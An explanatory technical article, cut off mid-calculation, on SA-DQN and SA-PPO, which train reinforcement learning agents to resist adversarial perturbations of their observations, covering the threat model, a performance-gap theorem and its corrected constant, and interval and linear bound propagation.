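# SA-DQN and SA-PPO: training reinforcement learning policies with bounds on how far perturbed observations can change their actions

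## Reinforcement learning agents that act on perturbed observations

SA-DQN and SA-PPO are methods for training reinforcement learning agents whose decisions change little when someone slightly alters what they observe. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced both. Each method adds one penalty to the loss that a standard training algorithm minimizes. The penalty grows when a small change in the observation could change the agent's action. "SA" stands for "state-adversarial", because the methods defend against an adversary who alters the agent's observations of the state.

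### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward. At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The agent then receives a numerical reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′, which may be partly random but depends only on s and a. This setup is a Markov decision process. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives a probability for every action.

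The agent's goal is a large return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

### DQN and PPO

A deep Q-network (DQN) suits problems with a small number of possible actions, such as the joystick moves of an Atari game. The network takes in an observation and outputs a Q-value, Q(s, a), for each action. The Q-value estimates the return the agent would get by taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. When playing, the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. During training, it also sometimes takes a random action, so that it tries actions whose current Q-values are low.

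The network learns from its own record of play. A memory stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), and each training step draws a random batch from it. For each transition the algorithm computes a target,

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

and nudges the weights to shrink the squared difference between y and Q(s, a). A slightly outdated copy of the network supplies the Q-values inside the target, because otherwise the target would shift with every update and the estimates could oscillate.

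A policy that picks the action with the highest value is brittle when two values are close. Suppose the network assigns 2.10 to "up" and 2.08 to "down". An input change that lowers the first value or raises the second by a few hundredths makes the agent move down at full speed, because it has no intermediate action to choose.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy directly and can handle continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint. The network outputs a probability distribution over actions, usually a Gaussian for continuous control. It computes the mean for each motor from the observation, and a learned standard deviation sets how far sampled actions tend to be from the mean. In the common setup, the standard deviation does not depend on the observation.

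PPO alternates between running its current policy and updating it. After each run, it estimates the advantage of each action taken, which is how much more return the action brought than the policy's average from that state. The update then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Large updates can ruin a policy, so PPO divides each action's new probability by its old one and clips this ratio in the training objective. With a clipping constant of 0.2, if an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, raising that probability above 0.12 doesn't improve the objective any further.

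PPO's clipping limits how much the policy changes at a given observation from one update to the next. It does not limit how much the policy differs between two nearly identical observations. An adversary exploits that difference, and SA-PPO adds protection against it.

### The threat

Standard DQN and PPO assume that the agent's observations are accurate. SA-DQN and SA-PPO address an adversary that replaces the true state s with some ŝ in the agent's observation at each step. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state and reward still depend on s because the adversary changes only what the agent sees. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) describes such an attacker as a man in the middle who can alter the pixels of a game frame before they reach the agent but cannot change the score. The paper also lets the attacker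 know the network's weights (a white-box attack), which makes the test harder than most real attacks would be.

The adversary cannot show just anything. It has to choose from a perturbation set around the true state:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

The perturbed observation must lie in an ℓ∞ ball around the true one. The ball's radius, ε, is the most the adversary can change any one coordinate. Because the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the adversary can change all of them at once by the full ε, each in whichever direction does the most damage.

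In Atari games the coordinates are pixels. An 8-bit pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, which the software rescales to run from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues set ε = 1/255, so the adversary can make every pixel up to one brightness level lighter or darker, a change too small for a person to notice. A common DQN input consists of four stacked frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Even if the adversary uses only whole brightness levels, it has up to 3 to the power 28,224 inputs to choose from. Because no training procedure can try them all, the method uses computed bounds on the network's outputs over the whole set of inputs.

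Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a standard DQN with perturbations of at most 0.004, roughly one brightness level. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps along the network's gradient towards an input that changes the chosen action. The agent's average score fell from 20.20 to −20.73 in Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, and from about 9,407 to zero in Road Runner.

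For simulated robots, the coordinates of an observation are physical readings. Hopper, a one-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator, observes quantities such as joint angles and velocities, which have very different natural scales. Normalizing each reading by its own mean and standard deviation puts them on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues use ε = 0.075, or 7.5% of a standard deviation, on the normalized readings of Hopper and of Humanoid, a two-legged figure with many more joints. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.4 radians, the adversary may misreport it by up to 0.03 radians, a little under two degrees. Protection against the adversary also covers ordinary sensor errors within the same bound.

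To the environment, an attacked agent is equivalent to an unattacked agent with a different policy, which applies the adversary to the state s and then applies π to the result. If this policy always stays close to π, the two policies earn similar returns, and a theorem about the performance gap makes this precise.

### One extra term in the loss

This suggests a simple recipe, which all the SA methods share:

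**total loss = ordinary loss + κ × SA regularizer**

The ordinary loss is the algorithm's original loss, which is the squared error of the Q-values for DQN and the clipped objective for PPO. The SA regularizer is a penalty added to it, and the penalty weight κ sets the strength of that penalty.

For SA-DQN, the regularizer takes the action with the highest Q-value at the true observation and measures how close any other action could come to exceeding its value within the perturbation set. The penalty is large if another action could have a higher value, and it stops falling once the chosen action leads by a large enough margin throughout the set.

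A stochastic policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, so SA-PPO compares distributions instead of single actions. Its regularizer is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the action distribution at the true observation and the distribution at any allowed perturbed observation. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. For Gaussian policies with a fixed spread, the regularizer depends only on how far the mean action can move relative to that spread. For example, a shift of 0.1 in a motor command produces a larger divergence in a policy that normally varies by 0.05 than in one that varies by 0.5.

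Setting κ to zero gives the original algorithm. If κ is very high, the agent could learn to minimize the penalty by ignoring its observations, and it would then play terribly. Much of the practical work is balancing the penalty against the ordinary loss.

### Earlier defenses

Researchers first tried adversarial training, which means attacking the agent while it learns in the hope that it adapts. Behzadan and Munir tested this on DQN agents playing Pong and Breakout. Once an agent had nearly finished learning, they began perturbing its observations, each with a fixed probability, by at most 0.004 per pixel. When they attacked 20% or 40% of the observations, the agents got worse for a time and then recovered. At 80% and 100%, the agents did not recover before the experiment ended. Behzadan and Munir suggest that an agent's memory of past play must contain enough perturbed examples before it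 can adapt to them. The agents that recovered played almost as well as before when they were not attacked, and better than agents trained without attacks when every observation was perturbed.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues (2018) trained a DQN variant and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions whose network outputs one definite action, in a similar way. They reported gains on tasks such as Mountain Car and Hopper, but they judged robustness mainly by how the agents performed when the environment's parameters changed. An agent can pass that test and still be vulnerable to an adversary who tampers with its observations.

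Zhang and colleagues report that earlier adversarial training had raised a DQN agent's score on Pong under attack from −21, the worst possible, to only about −5, so the agent still lost most of its games. Fischer and colleagues describe the underlying problem, which is that adversarial training applied directly to a Q-network can hurt it so badly that it never learns to play.

RS-DQN (Robust Student-DQN) splits the agent into two networks. A Q-network learns in the ordinary way, and a student network learns to imitate it. The student plays the game, both during training and afterwards, so only its training includes a defense. In one version, PGD perturbs each state, and the student is trained to choose the action that the Q-network prefers at the clean state. The other version propagates the entire perturbation set through the student as intervals and trains it to prefer that action everywhere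 in the set.

With the PGD version, the student averaged 15.87 on Pong under the attack that reduced the standard DQN's score to −20.73. A student whose observations were also attacked during training reached 18.13. The figure of −5 therefore understates what was possible by the end of 2019. But these results cover only four-step PGD, and a stronger attack might still succeed.

The interval version offered actual proof, at a price that varied a lot by game:

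| Game | Standard DQN, no attack | Provably trained RS-DQN, no attack | Average provable radius of RS-DQN, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.00 | 32.53 | 2.028 |
| Bank Heist | 222.00 | 154.00 | 1.373 |
| Pong | 20.20 | 5.13 | 1.075 |
| Boxing | 95.87 | 90.47 | 1.383 |
| Road Runner | 9,406.67 | 5,166.67 | 1.233 |

The last column gives the average size of the largest perturbation for which Fischer and colleagues could prove that the agent's action stays the same. For the standard DQN it was at most 0.001 levels, partly because the interval method gives very loose bounds on networks that weren't trained with it. RS-DQN lost almost none of the standard agent's score on Freeway and Boxing, but three quarters of it on Pong. The comparison slightly disadvantages RS-DQN, because the standard agent used its best snapshot from training while RS-DQN had to use its final weights.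 Even so, no agent was yet both provably steady and good at Pong. RS-DQN also needed a second network and twice as many network updates per training step.

### The 2020 paper and its reviewers

Zhang and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 19 March 2020. It put the defense into the DQN's own loss, without a student network, using tools from neural network verification, which proves statements about what a network can output. The abstract of that version covers DQN and DDPG. The version published at NeurIPS later that year also covers PPO and includes experiments on eleven environments and two new attacks for testing the agents. Zhang and colleagues continued to revise the paper until July 2021.

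The published NeurIPS reviews of the conference version, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), are mostly favorable. One reviewer thought the framework could unify a scattered field. Reviewers also raised doubts, which are more useful to a reader now than the praise.

The sharpest criticism concerned novelty. A reviewer wrote that smooth classifiers were already well known to be robust, and that virtual adversarial training, a method by Miyato and colleagues, used "exactly the same regularizer". This is largely fair for the KL penalty, since virtual adversarial training also penalizes the change in a network's output distribution under the worst small perturbation. The criticism fits the Q-network penalty less well, because that penalty compares action values rather than distributions. The link from smoothness to lost return is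 also particular to reinforcement learning, and the same reviewer praised the theorem that establishes it. The reviewer would also have liked a comparison of several smoothing techniques, a reasonable request for a paper whose central idea is smoothness.

Another reviewer criticized the experiments. The paper did not report how much results varied across separate training runs, so nobody could tell whether the smaller improvements were real. This matters more here than it would for image classifiers, because two reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can produce very different agents. The paper also neither explained nor varied its choice of ε. The reviewer suspected that the method needed a lot of computation and asked for running times. The reviewer called the attacks "quite weak", but also noted that one of the paper's new attacks did far more damage to PPO agents than the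 older ones. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer said that much had become clearer and that an improved version would suit the conference.

The most enthusiastic of the four reviewers asked what happens when a good policy has to change sharply between two neighboring states. A driver at a fork must go left or right, and a tiny difference in position may rightly decide which. Penalizing every sharp change would reduce reward in such cases even without an adversary. The reviewer was satisfied with a reply describing the method's limitations, but no choice of κ removes the conflict. If two states that call for different actions lie within ε of each other, the adversary can show the agent the same observation in both, and no policy that acts on that observation alone can tell them apart.

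## Why limiting changes in the policy limits the loss of return

The SA regularizer penalizes changes in the agent's actions, but the harm an adversary does is measured by how much return the agent loses. Theorem 5 of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* connects the two by putting an upper limit on the performance gap, which is the expected return without an adversary minus the expected return under the worst allowed adversary. The limit is proportional to how much the adversary can change the agent's action probabilities.

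### Theorem 5

The theorem measures this change by the total variation distance. For two distributions p and q over the same actions, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

Suppose an agent steers left, straight or right with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at the true observation, and with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at a perturbed one. The total variation distance between the two distributions is ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no action in common. It equals the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. In this example, the probabilities of "right" and of "anything but left" both rise by 0.1, and no set of actions changes by more. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.

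Let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy π on accurate observations, and Ṽ(s) the expected return under the worst adversary. The theorem is:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α × max over s and ŝ ∈ B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

The constant α depends on the discount factor and the largest possible reward, but not on the policy. Training can therefore lower the right-hand side only by making the action distributions at s and ŝ more alike.

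### Where the bound comes from

Let π′ be the policy the agent in effect follows under attack. The problem is then to limit how far the returns of two ordinary policies, π and π′, can differ. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) had already solved this problem in order to limit the damage that a single training update can do.

Their proof uses the discounted state distribution d_π(s), the share of its time that an agent following π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The expected return J(π) equals the average reward under this distribution divided by 1 − γ. If r_π(s) is the expected immediate reward in state s, the difference between the two returns splits into two sums:

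J(π) − J(π′) = 1/(1−γ) × { Σₛ d_π(s) [r_π(s) − r_π′(s)] + Σₛ [d_π(s) − d_π′(s)] r_π′(s) }

The first sum is the loss from taking worse actions in the same states, and the second is the loss from ending up in different states.

Let D be the total variation distance between π and π′, averaged over d_π, and let R_max be the largest absolute reward. At each state, the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities add up to twice the total variation distance, so the first sum is at most 2 R_max D.

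Achiam and colleagues bounded the second sum by limiting how much the two state distributions can differ. On each step, the changed actions alter the probabilities of the next state by up to 2D in total. That change carries over to every later step, with weights γ, γ² and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ). The state distributions therefore differ by at most 2γD/(1−γ), and the second sum is at most R_max times that bound.

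Theorem 5 follows because, at each state, the adversary cannot cause a larger distance than the worst observation in B(s) does, and an average over states cannot exceed the maximum.

### The corrected constant

Adding the two limits gives

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ 2 R_max D × [1/(1−γ) + γ/(1−γ)²]

= 2 R_max D × [(1−γ) + γ]/(1−γ)²

= 2 R_max D/(1−γ)²

so the constant should be α = 2 R_max/(1−γ)². The 2020 paper instead gives α = 2 [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] R_max. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found the cause: the original proof leaves out the factor 1/(1−γ) on the first term.

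They call the error minor, and in practice it is. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the printed constant is 19,802 and the correct one is 20,000. For any discount factor, the printed constant is at least three quarters of the correct one.

The theorem as printed is false, as a small example shows. In a good state, the action "work" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, while "quit" gives −1 and sends it to a bad state, where the reward is −1 forever. The agent always works when it sees the good state, but quits with probability 0.1 when it sees the bad one. The adversary may show it the bad state in place of the good one, so the largest total variation distance between its action distributions with and without the attack is 0.1. With γ = 0.5, the attack lowers the value of the good state from 2 to about 1.27, a loss of 0.73. The theorem bounds the loss by this distance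 times a constant, which is printed as 6 for this example and allows a loss of at most 0.6, but should be 8, which allows 0.8.

Andam and colleagues also use the average distance over the states that the unattacked agent visits, whereas Theorem 5 uses the maximum over all states. Their version is closer to practice, because the training code averages the penalty over sampled states. It can also give a much tighter limit. Suppose an adversary fully controls the agent's action in one state, which takes up 0.1% of the agent's discounted time, and has no influence anywhere else. With γ = 0.99, the limit on the loss is 20,000 using the maximum and 20 using the average.

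### How small the distance has to be

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every return lies between −100 and 100, so no adversary can reduce the agent's return by more than 200. Since α is 20,000, the bound is tighter than this only if the total variation distance is below 0.01.

For any discount factor γ, the bound stops being useful at a distance of about 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the agent's return depends mostly on the next hundred or so steps. A distance of 0.01 means that the adversary changes roughly one action in a hundred, so it can expect to change about one action within that horizon.

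One changed action can do great damage. In the example with the good and bad states, suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent quits with probability 0.01 when it sees the bad state. Its value falls from 100 to about −0.5, a drop of about half the largest conceivable loss. If quitting affected only that step's reward and left the agent in the good state, the same distance of 0.01 would reduce its value by only 2. The theorem gives a limit of 200 in both cases, because the limit does not depend on whether the agent can recover from a mistake.

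For a DQN agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value, the total variation distance at a state is 1 if some allowed perturbation changes the action, and 0 otherwise. A single state where the action can be changed therefore makes the original bound useless. The averaged version is useful only if such states make up less than 1% of the agent's discounted time.

During training, PPO updates a policy using states that the previous policy visited. Andam and colleagues derive a bound for this case, which adds 2α times the average distance between the new policy and the previous one. At α = 20,000, an average distance of 0.005 makes this extra term 200. PPO's clipping discourages large updates, but it allows much larger distances than this. With a clipping constant of 0.2, the distance would be 0.1 if every action's probability ratio were exactly at the clipping limit.

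Constants this large are also impractical as penalty weights. Achiam and colleagues noted that the penalties based on their theory are very steep when the discount factor is close to 1 and would allow only small training steps, so the researchers limited the size of each update directly. For the same reason, robust training methods have generally left α out of the loss, and researchers choose the penalty weight κ by trying several values.

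### From total variation to KL divergence

Total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions. Zhang and colleagues replace it with the KL divergence, which has a simple formula for Gaussian policies. Pinsker's inequality justifies the replacement:

D_TV(p, q) ≤ √(D_KL(p‖q)/2)

A KL divergence below 0.0002 therefore guarantees a total variation distance below 0.01. For the averaged bound, only the average KL divergence has to be below 0.0002, because the average of a square root is never larger than the square root of the average. The square root also means that lowering the limit on the loss from 200 to 20 requires a KL divergence a hundred times smaller, below 0.000002.

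For a Gaussian policy with the same standard deviation σ for every motor, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance between the mean actions at the true and the perturbed observation. Staying below 0.0002 means that the mean action may move by at most 2% of σ. An exact calculation of the total variation distance, which is close to d/(σ√(2π)) for small shifts, would allow 2.5%, so Pinsker's inequality costs little here. (The appendix of the 2020 paper gives twice this distance for Gaussians, because that calculation omits the factor ½ that the proof of Theorem 5 relies on.)

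These thresholds are very strict, and training doesn't enforce them. Training lowers the penalty on sampled states, which guarantees nothing about the states the agent meets later. The theorem is also about discounted returns, while experiments usually report the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode. Theorem 5 is best read as a reason to penalize changes in the action distribution, but evidence that a particular agent resists attacks has to come from tests or from bounds computed for that agent.

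The theorem guarantees that the loss of return is small when the distance is small, but the loss can also be small when the distance is large. For example, if two routes are equally good, an adversary who makes the agent switch between them doesn't reduce its return, but the regularizer still penalizes the switch.

### A small gap does not mean a high return

Zhang and colleagues use an environment with three states, S1, S2 and S3, arranged in a circle, to illustrate the effect of an adversary. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next. Leaving S1 gives a reward of 1, as does staying in S2 or S3. The other actions give no reward, and the discount factor is 0.99. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states in place of the true one.

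The paper's appendix contains a mistake. In its list of transitions, action 1 moves the agent from S2 to S3 and from S3 to S2. But in its list of rewards, action 1 earns a reward only when the agent stays in S2 or stays in S3, so the agent could never collect one for that action. The values that the paper reports fit the description above, with action 1 as "stay" and action 2 as "move on", so three of the six transitions are probably misprints.

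With that reading, the values are as follows:

| Policy | Value from S1, S2, S3 without attack | Value from S1, S2, S3 under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leave S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Stay or move on with equal probability | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 |

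Without an adversary, the first policy is the best one and collects a reward on every step. The adversary makes the agent take the wrong action every time by showing it S2 whenever it is in S1, and S1 whenever it is in S2 or S3.

All the other policies ignore the observation, so the adversary has no influence on them. Their total variation distance is zero, and Theorem 5 limits their performance gap to zero. Their returns still range from 0 to 100, depending on the policy and the starting state. The last row, which is not in the paper, shows that an agent can do better than the even coin toss without using the observation. Since the theorem gives all these policies the same bound, only the ordinary loss can push training towards the better ones.

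Zhang and colleagues use the same environment to prove two more results. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. This fails under attack because no deterministic policy here matches the coin toss from all three starting states. There may also be no policy that is best from every state. To earn 100 from S2 and S3, the agent must stay there whatever it sees. The adversary can show it S1, so it must also stay when it sees S1, and then it earns nothing when it starts in S1.

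### Later work on the bound

Other researchers have used Theorem 5 to analyze different defenses. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) applies it to a defense that maps observations to a limited set of representative values. The analysis assumes a Gaussian policy whose mean action is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it changes by at most a constant times the change in the observation. Under this assumption, the distance between the true and perturbed observations limits the loss of return, so a defense can also help by shrinking that distance before the observation reaches the policy. Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds for RADIAL and WocaR-RL, two related training methods. Both bounds include the same divergence term as the SA regularizer.

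In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) study pruning, which permanently sets some of a network's weights to zero. They bound the performance gap by α × c × L × ε, where ε is the perturbation radius, c converts a change in the network's output into a total variation distance, and L limits how strongly the output can react to the input. They compute L by measuring the size of each layer's weights and multiplying the results. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these measurements, so pruning cannot raise the bound.

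The section title overstates this result, which lowers only an upper limit on the loss. The actual loss can still grow. For example, a network might have two hidden units that both copy the input, and an output that adds three times the first and subtracts three times the second. The output is always zero, so no perturbation affects it. If we prune the second unit's connection to the output, the output becomes three times the input. L falls from 6 to about 4.2, but the network's true sensitivity rises from 0 to 3.

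The proof has smaller flaws too. It uses the uncorrected α, and for policies that choose among separate actions, it sets c to ¼, which is too low. If the network's outputs for two actions change from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1), the total variation distance is about 0.050, but the formula's bound is only 0.035. The proof also assumes that the adversary's perturbations lie in a Euclidean ball, whereas the experiments use an ℓ∞ ball, which reaches √n times as far when the observation has n coordinates. These flaws don't affect the comparison between a pruned and an unpruned network, since correcting them multiplies both bounds by the same factor.

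Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose, and their Hopper settings illustrate this. They use ε = 0.075, a discount factor of 0.99 and actions with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the bound is informative only if L is below about 0.033. With such a network, changing one sensor reading by a full standard deviation would move the mean action by at most a third of the standard deviation of the random noise that the policy adds. An agent that reacts so little probably could not keep its balance.

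The experiments compared agents pruned during training with unpruned agents trained with the SA regularizer. Hopper's return under attack rose as pruning increased to about 40% of the weights. HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, kept its return without an attack up to about 70% pruning. For Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, the return under attack rose at first and then collapsed beyond 50%. The collapse is compatible with the theorem because an agent that can no longer walk earns little return even without an attack, so an attack can't reduce it much further.

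## Computing the worst case over all allowed perturbations

The SA regularizer contains a maximum over every observation the adversary may show the agent. Finding this maximum exactly for a neural network is NP-complete, so the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Exact solvers exist for small networks, but they are too slow for training. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, allowed theirs up to ten minutes per image. SA-PPO on Hopper runs 976 rounds of updates, and each round goes through 2,048 observations ten times, so it must compute the maximum about 20 million times. At one second each, these computations alone would take almost eight months.

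*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (the SA paper, for short) offers two faster substitutes. Gradient search looks for a bad observation and uses the penalty at that observation, which may be lower than the true maximum. Bound propagation computes a limit that no allowed observation can exceed, which may be higher than the true maximum:

value found by gradient search ≤ true maximum ≤ computed bound

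### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two actions:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Q₁ = h₁, Q₂ = h₂ + 0.1

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the true observation is (1.0, 0.2) and ε is 0.1. Then Q₁ is 1.2 and Q₂ is 0.9, so the agent takes action 1. To change the action, the adversary must raise Q₂ − Q₁ from −0.3 to above zero.

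Both neurons have positive inputs for every allowed observation, so ReLU changes nothing, and

Q₂ − Q₁ = (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) − (x₁ + x₂) = 0.1 − 2x₂.

Since x₂ is at least 0.1, the difference is at most −0.1, and the agent always takes action 1. A real Q-network has thousands of neurons, many of which switch on or off within the perturbation set, so this kind of direct algebra is not possible.

### Gradient search

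Gradient search changes the observation step by step in the direction that raises the quantity of interest. Call that quantity g. For SA-DQN, g is the highest Q-value among the other actions minus the Q-value of the chosen action. PGD, the method that Fischer and colleagues used in their attacks, starts at the true observation. A typical version then repeats the following update K times:

ŝₖ₊₁ = ŝₖ + (ε/K) × sign(∇g(ŝₖ))

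The sign function turns each component of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. This suits an ℓ∞ ball, which limits each coordinate separately. K steps of size ε/K cannot leave the ball. With larger steps, PGD has to clip each coordinate back into its allowed range, which is the "projection" in its name.

In the small network, the gradient of Q₂ − Q₁ is 0 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. PGD therefore lowers x₂ from 0.2 to 0.1, where Q₂ − Q₁ reaches its true maximum of −0.1. Training then uses the observation PGD found as an ordinary input and adjusts the weights to lower g there.

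The search can also fail. Suppose the difference between two Q-values is 10 × ReLU(x − 1.05) − 0.1 for a single input x, whose true value is 1.0, and ε is again 0.1. At 1.0 the ReLU's output and slope are both zero, so PGD stays there and returns −0.1, although at x = 1.1 the difference is +0.4 and the agent would switch actions. More steps would not help, but a random starting point would help one time in four, when it lies above 1.05.

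Gowal and colleagues tested a small image classifier by running 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points, with ε = 0.1, on a picture of a handwritten eight. The network still classified the worst image they found as an eight, but an exhaustive search then found an allowed perturbation that made it classify the picture as a two. A low penalty from gradient search may therefore mean that the network is steady or that the search missed a bad observation.

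### Why SA-PPO adds noise to the search

Gradient search has another problem with the KL penalty. The divergence is never negative and is zero at ŝ = s, so the true observation is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. If PGD starts at the true observation, it never moves, and it returns a penalty of zero for every policy, however much perturbations change its actions.

For a policy with one input s, a mean action of 2s and a standard deviation of 0.5, an adversary that shifts the input by δ produces a KL divergence of (2δ)²/(2 × 0.5²) = 8δ², which has slope 16δ. With ε = 0.1, the largest divergence is 0.08, at either end of the allowed range. The slope is zero at δ = 0, but after a small shift in either direction, the gradient points toward the nearer end of the range.

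Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) provides this push by adding random noise at every step:

ŝₖ₊₁ = proj( ŝₖ + η ∇R(ŝₖ) + √(2η/β) ξ )

Here R is the penalty, η is the step size, ξ is a vector of standard normal random numbers, and proj clips each coordinate to its allowed range. The constant β is an inverse temperature, so a higher β means less noise. The noise can also move the search out of shallow local maxima. Methods that use the curvature of the penalty could also escape the minimum, but they require more computation. Starting PGD from a random point in the ball would be another simple remedy.

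The formula printed in the SA paper has a minus sign in front of the gradient, which would make the search minimize the penalty. The stated noise level is also odd. SA-PPO takes ten steps of size ε/10 with β = 10⁻⁵. With ε = 0.075, the formula gives the noise a standard deviation of about 39, so every step would end at a nearly random corner of the ball. The researchers probably meant 10⁻⁵ as the temperature itself, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.0004.

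### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest form of bound propagation, interval bound propagation (IBP), carries one interval per neuron from the input to the output.

IBP describes each interval by its center μ and its radius r. At the input, μ is the true observation and r is ε for every coordinate. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The sign of a weight makes no difference to the radius, because the adversary can move each input either way. The output of the layer then lies between μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. Convolutions follow the same rule, since they are linear too.

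IBP then applies ReLU to both ends of the interval, which is enough because a higher input to ReLU never gives a lower output. For example, an interval from −0.5 to 2 becomes one from 0 to 2. The next linear layer starts from the center and radius of this new interval.

For the small network, IBP gives the following intervals:

| Quantity | Center | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
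| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₁ | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| h₂ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Q₁ | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Q₂ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.1 |

According to these intervals, Q₂ could be as high as 1.1 while Q₁ is as low as 1.0. The upper bound on Q₂ − Q₁ is therefore +0.1, so IBP cannot certify that the agent keeps taking action 1.

Every interval in the table is exact, so the error must come from combining them. For h₂ to reach 1.0, x₁ must be 1.1 and x₂ must be 0.1, which makes h₁ 1.2. For h₁ to fall to 1.0, x₁ must be 0.9, and then h₂ is at most 0.8. No single observation produces both extremes, but IBP still allows for the combination because an interval doesn't record which inputs produced which value.

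Depth makes this worse. Suppose we stack ten layers that each output the sum and the difference of their two inputs, with biases that keep every neuron positive. Two such layers in a row double both inputs, so ten layers multiply the true radius by 32. IBP doubles the radius at every layer, for a factor of 1,024.

Gowal and colleagues remove part of the error by merging the last linear layer with the quantity to be bounded. They subtract one output's weights from the other's and compute a single interval for the difference, rather than computing an interval for each output and subtracting those. This helps with the Atari networks in the SA experiments, which add an estimate of the state's value to a separate estimate for each action. The state's value is the same for all actions, so it cancels out of the difference. Merging doesn't change the bound in the small network, because Q₁ and Q₂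 depend on different hidden neurons.

### Backward linear bounds

Backward linear bounds keep the information that IBP loses. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known version. CROWN produces a linear function of the input, rather than an interval, and this function lies above the quantity of interest throughout the perturbation set.

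The calculation starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. In the small network, the quantity of interest is

Q₂ − Q₁ = h₂ − h₁ + 0.1.

Replacing h₁ and h₂ with their formulas in terms of the inputs gives 0.1 − 2x₂. The two x₁ terms cancel, which could not happen when each neuron had only an interval. The maximum of this linear function over the ball is its value at the true observation plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, or −0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.1. This bound equals the true maximum and proves that the agent keeps taking action 1.

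This was easy because neither ReLU changed anything. *Fast and Complete* (2020), which describes the backward pass layer by layer, distinguishes three cases for a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u:

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and its output is z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive, and its output is 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the sign of z is uncertain, and the output must be replaced by linear limits.

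For an uncertain neuron, the upper limit is the straight line that meets the ReLU curve at both ends of the interval:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower limit. A common choice is α = 1 if u is larger than −l, and α = 0 otherwise, which keeps the gap between the line and the curve small. CROWN can set the upper and lower limits separately for each neuron. To compute an upper bound, it uses the upper line for neurons with a positive coefficient and the lower line for neurons with a negative one.

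Moving the true observation to (0.25, 0.2) makes one neuron uncertain. The input of h₂, x₁ − x₂, now lies between −0.15 and 0.25, while the input of h₁ is still always positive. The upper line for h₂ is

h₂ ≤ 0.625(x₁ − x₂) + 0.09375,

and substituting it gives

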